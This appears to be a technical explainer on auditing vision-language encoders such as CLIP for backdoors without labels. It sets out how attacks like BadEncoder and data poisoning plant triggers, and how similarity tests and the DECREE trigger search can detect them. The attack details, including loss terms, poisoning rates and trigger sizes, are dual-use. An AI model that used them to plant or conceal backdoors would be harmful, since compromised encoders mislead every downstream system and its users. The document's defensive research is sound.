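# Detecting Backdoors in Vision-Language Encoders Without Labelled Data

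## Encoders, backdoors and what an auditor without labels can see

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. You can picture an embedding as an arrow whose direction represents the input's meaning, so the arrows for two photographs of dogs point roughly the same way, while those for a dog and a bridge do not. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. A vision-language encoder combines an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space, so the embedding of a dog picture is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog".

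Training a large encoder is expensive, so most developers download one that somebody else trained, and it may contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored encoder works about as well as a clean one, so ordinary quality checks do not reveal the backdoor. An auditor usually has no labelled data and does not know what the trigger looks like.

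### How CLIP trains two encoders together

The best-known vision-language encoder is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They used the text that already accompanied each image in place of manually assigned class labels.

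Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. The image encoder embeds the *N* images, the text encoder embeds the *N* texts, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of these *N* × *N* similarities, *N* belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. Contrastive learning raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image *i* and text *j*, and $\tau$ for the "temperature", a number that controls how heavily small differences in similarity count and that CLIP learns along with its other parameters. The loss that training tries to make small is

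$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image *i* out of all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text *i* out of all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the loss compared each image's own text with 32,767 wrong ones.

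The formula contains only distances between embeddings, with no classes such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker also works with these distances. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a backdoor in a contrastive model changes the geometry of the embeddings as well as the boundaries between output classes, which is why defences built around labels fall short.

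### One encoder, many systems

The same embeddings can be used for different tasks. A search engine compares the embedding of a query with the stored embeddings of its images. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for each candidate class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and assigns the image to the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. This takes no further training and no labelled images. Radford and colleagues used it to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. A developer who has some labelled images can also embed them and train a small classifier on the embeddings, called a linear probe if it is a single linear layer.

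Larger models also reuse the encoder. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), models such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, typically take CLIP's image encoder and leave its weights frozen. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a two-layer network passes 576 image tokens from the encoder to the language model Vicuna, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). That paper's experiments train only this connecting network. Text encoders are also widely reused. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists text-image retrieval, image generation from text and zero-shot classification among their uses. It illustrates the danger with a trigger that makes a text encoder return the embedding of "cat" whatever else the prompt contains, so every system that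 uses the encoder receives the wrong embedding when the trigger is present.

A fault in the encoder becomes a fault in everything built on it. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called BadVision, which joins a backdoored image encoder to a clean language model. The combined system misbehaves both in answering questions about images and in captioning them. Inspecting the language model would not reveal the fault, which is in the encoder.

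### What a backdoor does to an encoder

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case. A clean photograph of a ship has an embedding close to that of "a photo of a ship", and a zero-shot classifier labels it correctly. If the encoder has a backdoor for a particular small patch, pasting that patch into the photograph moves its embedding close to that of "a photo of a truck", and the classifier labels it "truck". The same patch has the same effect on a photograph of a bird.

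The patch is the trigger. The target is whatever the attacker wants triggered inputs to resemble, which is a caption here and an image in some other attacks. More loosely, the class "truck" is also called the target. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that are treated as the target. A patch trigger covers a small area of the image, while an image-wide trigger is a faint, often unnoticeable pattern spread over the whole image.

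In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) carried out nearly the same attack on OpenAI's CLIP, with a picture of a truck as the target. They tested it on STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Zero-shot classification labelled 99.96% of the triggered images "truck", compared with 10.08% for the clean CLIP, which is about the share of trucks in the test set. On images without the trigger, zero-shot accuracy fell from 94.60% to 92.80%, and the accuracy of a trained classifier fell only from 97.09% to 96.69%. Few developers would worry about such small losses, and most would have no earlier figure for comparison.

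Jia and colleagues retrained a finished encoder, as someone might before republishing a well-known model under a new name. An attacker can also plant examples in the training data and leave the training to others. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) altered 0.01% of a training set of 3 million image-caption pairs, or about 300 pairs, and reached a success rate of about 50% against zero-shot classification. This route is more awkward for auditors because they can't rule it out by trusting the publisher. An honest publisher who trains on scraped data can release a backdoored encoder without knowing it.

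Feng and colleagues summarise BadEncoder as training the encoder to have three properties. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $x$ an ordinary image, $r$ the target image, and $x \oplus e$ the image $x$ with the trigger $e$ pasted in.

- **Clean inputs stay put:** $f'(x)$ is close to $f(x)$.
- **The target stays put:** $f'(r)$ is close to $f(r)$.
- **Triggered inputs move to the target:** $f'(x \oplus e)$ is close to $f'(r)$, whatever $x$ shows.

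Each property corresponds to one term in the attacker's loss, and Jia and colleagues tested the effect of removing each term. They used a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and attacked an STL-10 classifier built on it. With all the terms in place, the attack success rate was 99.73%. It fell to 9.48% without the term for triggered inputs and to 59.15% without the term for the target. Without the term for clean inputs, accuracy fell to 50.08%, from 76.14% with the clean encoder, and the attack success rate fell to 9.09% because the classifier no longer recognised the target picture as a truck.

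That last failure points to a weakness of the attack, because triggered images get whatever label the classifier gives the target picture, even if it is wrong. When Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier mislabelled them. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.24%.

The requirements on clean inputs and on the target hide the backdoor from the auditor. Because of them, accuracy tests reveal little, and so does a side-by-side comparison with the original encoder on ordinary images. Poisoned training data hides a backdoor in a similar way without any special term, because the other 99.99% of the data still trains the normal behaviour. Carlini and Terzis saw no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy in their backdoored models. The requirement on triggered inputs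 makes the backdoor detectable, because images with nothing in common except a patch receive nearly the same embedding. Most label-free tests look for some trace of that clustering.

Feng and colleagues group attacks into four pairings, based on the kind of target and the kind of data the corrupted encoder learned from. In each pairing's name, the first word is the kind of target and the second is the kind of data.

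| Pairing | Encoder learned from | Trigger sits in | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-on-image | images alone | an image | an image |
| Image-on-pair | image-text pairs | an image | an image |
| Text-on-pair | image-text pairs | an image | a caption |
| Text-on-text | text alone | a text | a text |

The BadEncoder attack on CLIP is image-on-pair, and the poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis is text-on-pair. The meanings of these terms vary between papers. Wang and colleagues use "text-on-pair" for a trigger in the text with an image as the target, which is nearly the reverse, so it helps to check each paper's definition before comparing results.

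### What the auditor has to work with

Wang and colleagues sort defences by what the defender examines. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for planted examples, so it can't help someone who has only the finished encoder, as with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger while the system is running. This can protect a deployed system, but it cannot reveal a backdoor in the encoder until someone attacks. Model-level detection determines whether the encoder itself has a backdoor, ideally before anyone builds on it. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic approach and also the hardest. It is hard because the auditor has to find evidence of a trigger without having a single example of it.

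An auditor with labelled data for the right task can train a classifier on top of the encoder and test how easily other images can be misclassified as each class. Without labels, the auditor cannot measure accuracy, has no list of classes to test, and has no correct answer against which to check the result for a triggered image. Huang and colleagues say that vision encoders are particularly hard to defend because the defender lacks labels.

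Methods differ a good deal in what they assume an auditor without labels can access, and their results are hard to compare without knowing these assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume full access to the weights, but no knowledge of the training data, the trigger, the target or the systems that will use the encoder. With the weights, the auditor can compute which small change to an input would move its embedding in a given direction. Trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that acts as a trigger, normally depends on this. Other methods need only embeddings. The detector of Huang and colleagues works from a single test image and the embeddings of altered copies of it, so in principle it could run on an encoder whose owner keeps the weights private.

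Unlabelled images are usually easy to get, but they don't always resemble the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues ask for less than a tenth of the original training data or, failing that, a shadow dataset of unlabelled images from another source. Huang and colleagues warn that input-level detectors that rely on such substitutes work much less well when the images differ from the training data.

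Using a list of class names with CLIP takes almost no effort, because the text encoder turns each name into an embedding. The list helps only if it includes the attacker's target or something near it.

Some auditors also have a reference model, a version of the encoder that they assume to be clean. For example, an auditor checking a third party's fine-tuned copy of CLIP can compare it with OpenAI's original release. There may be nothing to compare with if the auditor suspects the original release itself.

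### Why scanning label by label falls short

Researchers had good backdoor scanners for ordinary classifiers before anyone attacked encoders, so reusing them is a natural first idea. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes inputs into that class. In a clean classifier, these patterns tend to be similar in size. A backdoor is a shortcut into one class, so that class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Neural Cleanse measures how far the class stands out with an anomaly index, and counts the classifier as backdoored if the index exceeds 2. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) raises the activity of individual neurons and reconstructs candidate triggers from those that strongly change the output. It then measures how often the reconstructed triggers succeed, using a success rate of 0.88 as its threshold.

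Neural Cleanse and ABS cannot take an encoder as input, because an encoder has no classes, but the auditor can train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as the target. They then trained three classifiers on this encoder and ran both scanners on each. Both scanners detected the backdoor in the classifier for SVHN, which has "one" among its classes. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 and ABS a success rate of 1.00. Both scanners missed the backdoor in the other two classifiers, with values of 1.23 and 0.44 for STL-10 and 1.49 and 0.36 for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

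Feng and colleagues attribute these misses to the missing target class. An auditor would have to guess which task the attacker had in mind, and would then need labelled data for that task, which may be private. This seems right as a practical objection but looks incomplete as an explanation. A traffic-sign classifier still receives nearly identical embeddings for the triggered images, so it should assign most of them to one sign, whichever lies nearest to a digit one. In principle, Neural Cleanse could find the shortcut to that sign. Feng and colleagues do not report which classes the two classifiers that passed assigned to the triggered images, so the reason for the misses remains open.

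Neural Cleanse can also fail when the classifier includes the target class. Jia and colleagues ran it on classifiers for the tasks they had attacked and got indices of 1.940 for GTSRB, 1.340 for SVHN and 1.251 for STL-10, all below the detection threshold. The SVHN figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.18 that Feng and colleagues obtained on what appears to be nearly the same set-up. Their result is only just above the threshold and comes from one classifier, so it is weak evidence that the method works. In a further comparison by Feng and colleagues, where the target class was always present, Neural Cleanse missed one backdoored encoder and ABS missed none.

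MNTD, another older approach, needs no labels to examine a suspect model. It trains many clean and many backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders, using 200 of each kind, and averaged 0.52 accuracy on six test encoders, where guessing gives 0.5. They concede that more training models might have helped, and MNTD's inventors used up to 2,048 of each. But Feng and colleagues estimate that making one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours. At that rate, training the 2,048 backdoored encoders alone, one after another, would take more than eleven years.

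Zero-shot use does not even involve a trained classifier. The system compares an image with the user's captions and picks the most similar one, so Neural Cleanse has no trained output classes to go through and ABS has no classifier neurons to stimulate. An auditor could write a list of captions and treat them as classes, but as with the traffic signs, the attacker's target may not be on the list, and the user can later choose different captions. Testing a trained classifier instead does not rule out a backdoor in zero-shot use, because Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work against zero-shot classification even when a linear probe on the same encoder is not vulnerable to it.

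## Comparing embeddings with and without a suspected trigger

Scanners for ordinary classifiers need a list of classes, but an auditor can do without one by measuring the embeddings directly. This is easiest when the auditor already has a suspected trigger, such as a small square that keeps appearing in misclassified images, a pattern from a published attack, or the output of an automated search. The auditor then tests whether adding the trigger to unrelated images makes their embeddings more similar. The test requires only unlabelled images and the ability to run the encoder, so it also works when the encoder's weights are private.

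### Running the test

1. Collect a varied set of unlabelled images, perhaps a thousand.
2. Embed them and scale each embedding to length 1.
3. Stamp the suspected trigger on a copy of every image.
4. Embed the stamped copies and scale those embeddings too.
5. Compare the two sets.

The images should be varied because photographs of dogs, for example, already have similar embeddings, which leaves little room for a trigger to pull them closer. The auditor should stamp the images after resizing and cropping them, since a crop can cut off a patch in the corner. The patch's position can also matter. Carlini and Terzis planted 75 examples with the patch always in the upper left corner, and the backdoor was weaker when they stamped the test images at random positions. An auditor who is unsure of the position should try several.

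Three measurements help compare the sets. Let $f'$ be the suspect encoder, $u_i$ the scaled embedding of image $x_i$, and $v_i$ the scaled embedding of the stamped copy $x_i \oplus e$. The first is the mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set, written $M'_0$ for the original images and $M'_e$ for the stamped ones. A backdoor should make $M'_e$ much larger than $M'_0$.

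The second measure is the cosine between each image's embedding before and after stamping, $u_i \cdot v_i$, averaged over the images. It shows how far the stamp moves the embeddings, but not whether they end up in the same place. A patch that merely disrupts the encoder could move each embedding far in a different direction. The before-and-after cosine would then be low, while the mean pairwise similarity would hardly rise.

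The third measurement needs a reference model $f$. The auditor repeats the test on $f$, which gives $M_0$ and $M_e$, and subtracts one rise from the other:

$$D = (M'_e - M'_0) - (M_e - M_0)$$

If the stamp moves image embeddings closer together by the same amount in both encoders, $D$ is about zero. A large positive $D$ means that the stamp has a much stronger effect in the suspect encoder than in the reference model.

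### Mean pairwise similarity as the length of an average

A set of 1,024 images has over a million ordered pairs, but the auditor doesn't have to go through them. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, and a sum of dot products can be regrouped:

$$M = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_i \cdot u_j = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\right)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j\right) = \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$$

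Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of the embeddings. The mean pairwise similarity is therefore the squared length of $\bar{u}$, provided the sum covers all ordered pairs, including each embedding paired with itself. The average is short when the embeddings point in many directions, because they largely cancel, and has length 1 when they all point the same way.

Take three images with embeddings in two dimensions, and a trigger that pulls them towards a target at (0, 1):

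| | Before stamping | After stamping | Before-and-after cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Image 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Image 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Average embedding | (0, 0.33) | (0, 0.87) | |
| Squared length of the average | 0.11 | 0.75 | |

Averaging the similarities over all pairs gives the same result. After stamping, images 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, as do images 2 and 3, while images 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.28. Each similarity counts twice, once in each order, and the three self-pairs add 1 each. The total is 6.76, and dividing by nine pairs gives 0.75. Image 2's embedding does not move because it is already at the target, so a high before-and-after cosine for a few images is not evidence against a backdoor.

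Some programs leave out the self-pairs, which changes the result to $(NM - 1)/(N - 1)$. In the example, 0.75 becomes 0.63. With 1,024 images and a similarity of 0.2193, the result is 0.2185, so the choice matters only for small sets.

The same regrouping works for a single image, whose average similarity to the whole set is $u_i \cdot \bar{u}$. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, call an image's average similarity to the other images its "conformity". On MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, they found a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and the cosine to the mean vector. The relation is not exact because they averaged the embeddings before scaling them to length 1. An auditor can use each stamped image's average similarity to tell which ones have joined a cluster.

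### The backdoor z-score

How large a rise is suspicious depends partly on how much the similarity of clean pairs varies. Carlini and Terzis took this into account in 2021 with their backdoor z-score, which divides the rise by the spread among clean pairs:

$$z = \frac{M'_e - M'_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between pairs of unstamped images. The printed definition divides by the variance, $\sigma_0^2$, which appears to be a slip. Carlini and Terzis report a similarity of 0.78 between triggered images and about 0.1 between natural ones, and describe the difference as five standard deviations. That implies a $\sigma_0$ of about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37 instead of 5.

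They devised the z-score to study attacks with less compute. Measuring attack success rates at three levels of poisoning had required training 32 models for each configuration, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The z-score varied less from model to model, so eight models per data point were enough. They justified using it in place of attack success rate by showing that the chance of two images sharing a label rises exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings.

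Their experiments used a CLIP-style model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which covers less than 1% of the image. The attack failed with 2 × 2 patches and began to succeed at 4 × 4. With 75 poisoned examples among 3 million, a patch in a fixed position gave a z-score of 2.5, and a patch in random positions gave nearly zero. Above roughly 300 poisoned examples, random placement produced the stronger backdoor, which worked wherever the patch appeared. Encoders with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, those with 5 million gave z-scores of sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and those with 30 million always gave z-scores between 5.1 and 5.9.

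These early results come from small models and from backdoors whose trigger the experimenters knew. An auditor with a suspected trigger can compute the same score, but should be careful about borrowing a threshold. Feng and colleagues included an encoder whose target was a caption among their backdoored test cases only if its z-score was above 2.5. They used this cutoff to select strong backdoors for testing, so an encoder that scores 2 may still be backdoored.

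The score also has a ceiling, because mean pairwise similarity cannot exceed 1. In the model of Carlini and Terzis, where clean pairs average 0.1, the score would be only about 6.6 even if the trigger collapsed all embeddings onto one point. If clean pairs averaged 0.47 with the same spread, the ceiling would be about 3.9. The same backdoor can therefore get quite different scores on two encoders. The score measures how large the effect is compared with the variation between pairs. It does not give the probability that the effect arose by chance, so a score of 5 does not have the usual meaning of a five-standard-deviation result.

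### A measurement on 1,024 images

Feng and colleagues made the comparison on a clean encoder and a backdoored one, both trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,024 random images from that dataset. Their default trigger for images of this size is a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the lower right corner, which covers 9.8% of the image. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the others are calculated from them.

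| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger | Rise | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 | 0.0729 | 9% |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 | 0.7462 | 99% |

Without the trigger, the two encoders differ by only 0.025, which is too little to raise suspicion. With the trigger, the embeddings of a typical pair of images are about 73 degrees apart on the clean encoder and only 8 degrees apart on the backdoored one. With the clean encoder as the reference model, $D$ is 0.67.

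The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single comparison under easy conditions. The encoders are small, the trigger is large relative to the image, and Feng and colleagues kept only strong backdoors for their main experiments, requiring a success rate of at least 99% for attacks with a picture as the target. The table shows what a strong backdoor looks like when the auditor has exactly the right trigger, but not how small a rise an auditor could still trust as a sign of a backdoor.

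### Why triggered embeddings cluster

The clustering follows from the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder to place the embedding of every triggered image close to that of one target image, which also places the triggered images' embeddings close to each other.

The identity turns this into a lower limit. Let $t$ be the target's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the triggered images and the target. The average triggered embedding $\bar{v}$ then satisfies $\bar{v} \cdot t = c$. A vector cannot be shorter than its component in any direction, so if $c$ is positive, $\bar{v}$ has a length of at least $c$, and

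$$M'_e \geq c^2$$

If the triggered images have an average similarity of 0.9 to the target, their mean pairwise similarity is at least 0.81. The attacker therefore cannot bring the images close to one target while keeping them far from each other. The auditor doesn't need to know the target, because $M'_e$ depends only on the stamped images.

The limit is much weaker when the target is a caption. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, which is known as the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding on 5,000 image-caption pairs. Combined with the paper's figures for pairs of images and pairs of texts, this implies an average similarity of only about 0.15 between an image and a text. Researchers still dispute the cause of the gap. *Decipher the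 Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists random initialisation, the contrastive loss itself, insufficient training and flaws in the training data among the proposed explanations.

To fool a zero-shot classifier, a triggered image only has to be closer to the target caption than to the other captions. A similarity of 0.3 might be enough, which would put the lower limit on $M'_e$ at 0.09. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless measured 0.78 in their caption-target attack, probably because they pasted the same patch on many different images and paired them with captions about the same thing, so the patch was the only reliable clue to the caption. The embeddings clustered because of how the encoder learned this association. The arithmetic does not guarantee such clustering, and some backdoors leave their triggered embeddings more spread out.

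### Why the baseline is not zero

A mean pairwise similarity of 0.5 is normal for CLIP, even though unrelated directions have a similarity of 0, because CLIP's embeddings occupy a narrow cone around a common direction. On the 5,000 MS-COCO pairs, Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 among the image encoder's embeddings and 0.51 among the text encoder's. Even the least similar pair of images had a positive similarity, 0.05.

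As a check on these figures, Levi and Gilboa found that the mean image vector is 0.94 times as long as the vector of standard deviations, which measures the spread around the mean. The mean therefore accounts for about $0.94^2/(1 + 0.94^2)$, or 47%, of the squared length of a typical embedding. Because the embeddings have nearly the same length, this fraction is also roughly their mean pairwise similarity. For texts, the ratio is 1.03, which gives 51%. Both results match the direct measurements. However, the two groups used the same collection of photographs, so the agreement confirms the geometry but does not show that 0.47 holds for other images.

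An absolute similarity threshold can fail badly. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet with random weights gives pairs of images an average similarity of 0.99, as high as the similarity between triggered images in Feng and colleagues' backdoored encoder. The auditor therefore has to measure how far similarity rises above the encoder's own baseline on the same images without the trigger.

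The common direction also raises the cosine between an image's embeddings with and without the trigger. Suppose a backdoor in CLIP moved every image onto the embedding of an ordinary photograph. The average cosine would still be about 0.47, because two ordinary photographs are that similar on average. An auditor who expected a successful trigger to drive the cosine towards zero would miss the backdoor.

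### What else can pull images together

A patch hides part of the picture. If it covered the whole image, all the stamped copies would be identical, and every encoder would give a mean pairwise similarity of 1. Smaller patches have a weaker effect of the same kind, which may account for the rise of 0.07 on the clean encoder of Feng and colleagues. The patch's appearance may also matter. Levi and Gilboa had the impression from looking at examples that photographs with large uniform backgrounds often have a high average similarity to other images. This is only a hint that a plain white square could have a stronger effect than a detailed patch, because the observation was informal and the caption to one of their figures suggests the opposite.

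Written words are a more serious problem for CLIP. In a typographic attack, somebody adds text to an image to change what the model recognises, and this works even if nobody has planted a backdoor. *Dyslexify* (2025) credits Goh and colleagues (2021) with first describing the attack and attributes the weakness to CLIP's training on text that accompanies images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes their basic demonstration, in which CLIP classified an object as whatever was handwritten on its label. The paper also cites work that traces the effect to particular components in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder.

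Misleading words in an image commonly cause a fairly large drop in vision-language models' accuracy. *SCAM* (2025) provides photographs of real scenes with a misleading handwritten word, matching photographs without it, and versions with the word added digitally. *Not What You Asked For* reports that 99 models lost an average of 26% in accuracy on the photographs with the misleading words. If the suspected trigger is a sticker reading "truck", a clean CLIP model may well move the embeddings of many stamped images towards those of trucks, which could raise their mean pairwise similarity even without a backdoor.

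### Control patches and a clean reference model

The auditor can repeat the test with other patches of the same size in the same position to check whether the effect is specific to the suspected trigger. If these patches raise the mean pairwise similarity as much as the suspected trigger does, the loss of image content is enough to explain the increase. If the suspected trigger raises it much more than any of them, covering that much of the image cannot fully explain the increase.

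The number of control patches limits how strong this evidence can be. If the suspected trigger were just another patch of the same kind, it would beat 19 random patches one time in 20, and 99 patches one time in 100. The comparison is only fair if the controls resemble the trigger in the ways that might affect a clean encoder. Coloured noise, for example, is a poor control for a plain white square. The controls for a trigger with writing on it should include other words in the same size and style, and those for a faint image-wide trigger should be other patterns of the same strength spread over the whole image.

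Control patches can also hide a backdoor if they are too similar to the trigger. Feng and colleagues observed that a backdoored encoder learns only part of its trigger's features, so an encoder with a white square as its trigger might also react to a pale grey one. An auditor who used only pale squares as controls could see a large rise for all of them and wrongly conclude that any patch would cause it.

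Some patterns, such as words, strongly affect even clean encoders, and testing a random patch will not reveal this. The auditor can check for it by applying the same stamp to a clean reference model. If the effect is the same, the auditor has no evidence that anyone planted the stamp as a trigger in the suspect encoder. Feng and colleagues included this control and found that the white square raised the similarity by only 0.07 on the clean encoder. They did not report results for other patches of equal size on the two encoders in that comparison.

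Jia and colleagues show why an auditor who counts labels instead of measuring similarity needs a clean encoder as a reference. They stamped the trigger on SVHN house numbers and classified the images with CLIP's zero-shot method. The backdoored CLIP assigned 100% of the stamped images to the target digit, but the clean CLIP also assigned 53.55% of them to it. The clean classifier was right on only 11.73% of unstamped images, so most of its choices had little to do with the digits. Without that reference, an auditor could easily mistake a preference for one digit for a weak backdoor.

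The best reference is the model the suspect was made from. An auditor who has it can compare the two models' embeddings of each image. If the attacker kept the embeddings of clean inputs close to the originals, as Jia and colleagues did, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings should be high for unstamped images and images with control patches, and fall sharply for images with the real trigger. Benign fine-tuning also moves embeddings, so a fall is suspicious only if it is much larger with the trigger than without it.

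This direct comparison does not work with an independently trained reference encoder. Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times and found that its embeddings occupied a different cone each time, so the same direction can mean different things in two encoders' spaces. The auditor can still compare how much the suspected trigger raises mean pairwise similarity in each encoder, because each rise is measured against that encoder's own baseline.

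If the suspect and reference encoders were trained on the same poisoned collection of web images, both may have the backdoor, and $D$ would then be close to zero. Control patches help because the planted trigger should still stand out from other patches on either encoder. However, they cannot show whether somebody planted the weakness, since some clean encoders also react strongly to particular small patterns. To determine that, the auditor needs a reference model with a separate training history, ideally one whose training data they have reason to trust.

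## Searching an image encoder for an unknown trigger

The stamping test needs a suspected trigger, and an auditor who has just downloaded an encoder usually has none. DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for the smallest patch that gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding. If that patch is small enough, DECREE classifies the encoder as backdoored. Huang and colleagues describe it as the first method for detecting whether an encoder contains a backdoor, and the inventors of several later attacks have tested whether their attacks evade it.

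### A meeting point in place of a target

DECREE adapts the trigger search that Neural Cleanse runs for each class so that it needs no target class. The search only has to find a trigger that brings the embeddings of stamped images close together, anywhere in the embedding space.

The search looks for a patch that gives unrelated images similar embeddings. This is easy on a backdoored encoder because the attacker's training has gathered triggered images around the target's embedding, in what Feng and colleagues call a dense area. The trigger moves any image there, and part of the trigger is often enough. A clean encoder has no such shortcut, so a patch must hide or drown out much of what distinguishes the images. Since a patch that covers the whole image works on any encoder, the search measures how small a working patch can be.

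Without classes, DECREE finds only one patch per encoder, so it can't compare patches from the same encoder. It relies instead on a fixed threshold, which has to suit encoders of very different sizes and designs.

### Mask and pattern

Two arrays describe the patch. The pattern $t$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the pattern replaces the image at that pixel. For row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$, the stamped image $x'$ is

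$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,t_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.8, the pattern has 0.2 there, and the mask value is 0.25, the stamped pixel has brightness 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Mask values are continuous because the search works by small adjustments. A mask with a small total can therefore be a small opaque patch or a faint tint over the whole picture.

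Here, $m$ always marks the part of the image that the patch replaces. In the stamping formula that Feng and colleagues print, $m$ is instead the share of the original pixel that is kept. They then minimise the size of $m$ and treat it as the size of the trigger. Taken literally, this would reward a patch that covers the whole image. The definition used here fits the sizes they report.

### The search

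1. Start with a random mask and a random pattern.
2. Stamp them on a batch of unlabelled images, for example 128.
3. Embed the stamped images and compute their mean pairwise similarity $M$.
4. Use the encoder's gradients to work out how a small change in each mask and pattern value would change $M$.
5. Adjust both arrays so that $M$ rises above 0.99 and the mask gets smaller.
6. Repeat with further batches until the mask stops shrinking.

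Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(m,t) > 0.99$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask's values. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between two embeddings.

The two aims conflict because a smaller mask leaves more of each image visible. A standard way to handle this is to minimise a single quantity, $\lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda M$. The program raises the weight $\lambda$ while the similarity is too low and lowers it once the similarity is high enough, which lets the mask shrink again.

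The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout, but the auditor, unlike in the stamping test, needs access to them in order to compute gradients.

### The score

A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image, so the raw size of the mask says little by itself. Feng and colleagues divide it by the largest L1 norm that an input can have, which belongs to an image with the value 1 in every pixel and every colour channel. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, that is $3HW$. They count the mask once per channel as well, so an opaque 10 × 10 square has size 300. The threes cancel, and the score is simply the average mask value:

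$$\text{score} = \frac{3\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}}{3HW} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

For a 32 × 32 colour image, the largest possible mask norm is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. On ten small encoders with a truck picture as the target, the search found masks with an average norm of 171.65, which gives a score of 171.65 / 3,072 = 0.056. This average equals the norm of about 57 fully covered pixels, or a square about 7.6 pixels wide.

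DECREE flags an encoder if its score is below 0.1. The threshold corresponds to an opaque square of about 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 image and about 71 × 71 pixels on a 224 × 224 image.

Feng and colleagues defend this value with an experiment on trigger size. They planted white squares from 5 × 5 pixels (2.4% of the image) to 14 × 14 (19.1%), and the average scores rose only from 0.012 to 0.049. Even the largest trigger scored far below the fraction of the image it covered, because the encoder learns only part of the planted pattern. They add that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous to use. This is a reasonable argument that patch triggers of plausible size will score below 0.1, but only measurements of clean encoders can show whether those encoders score above it.

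### What the search recovers

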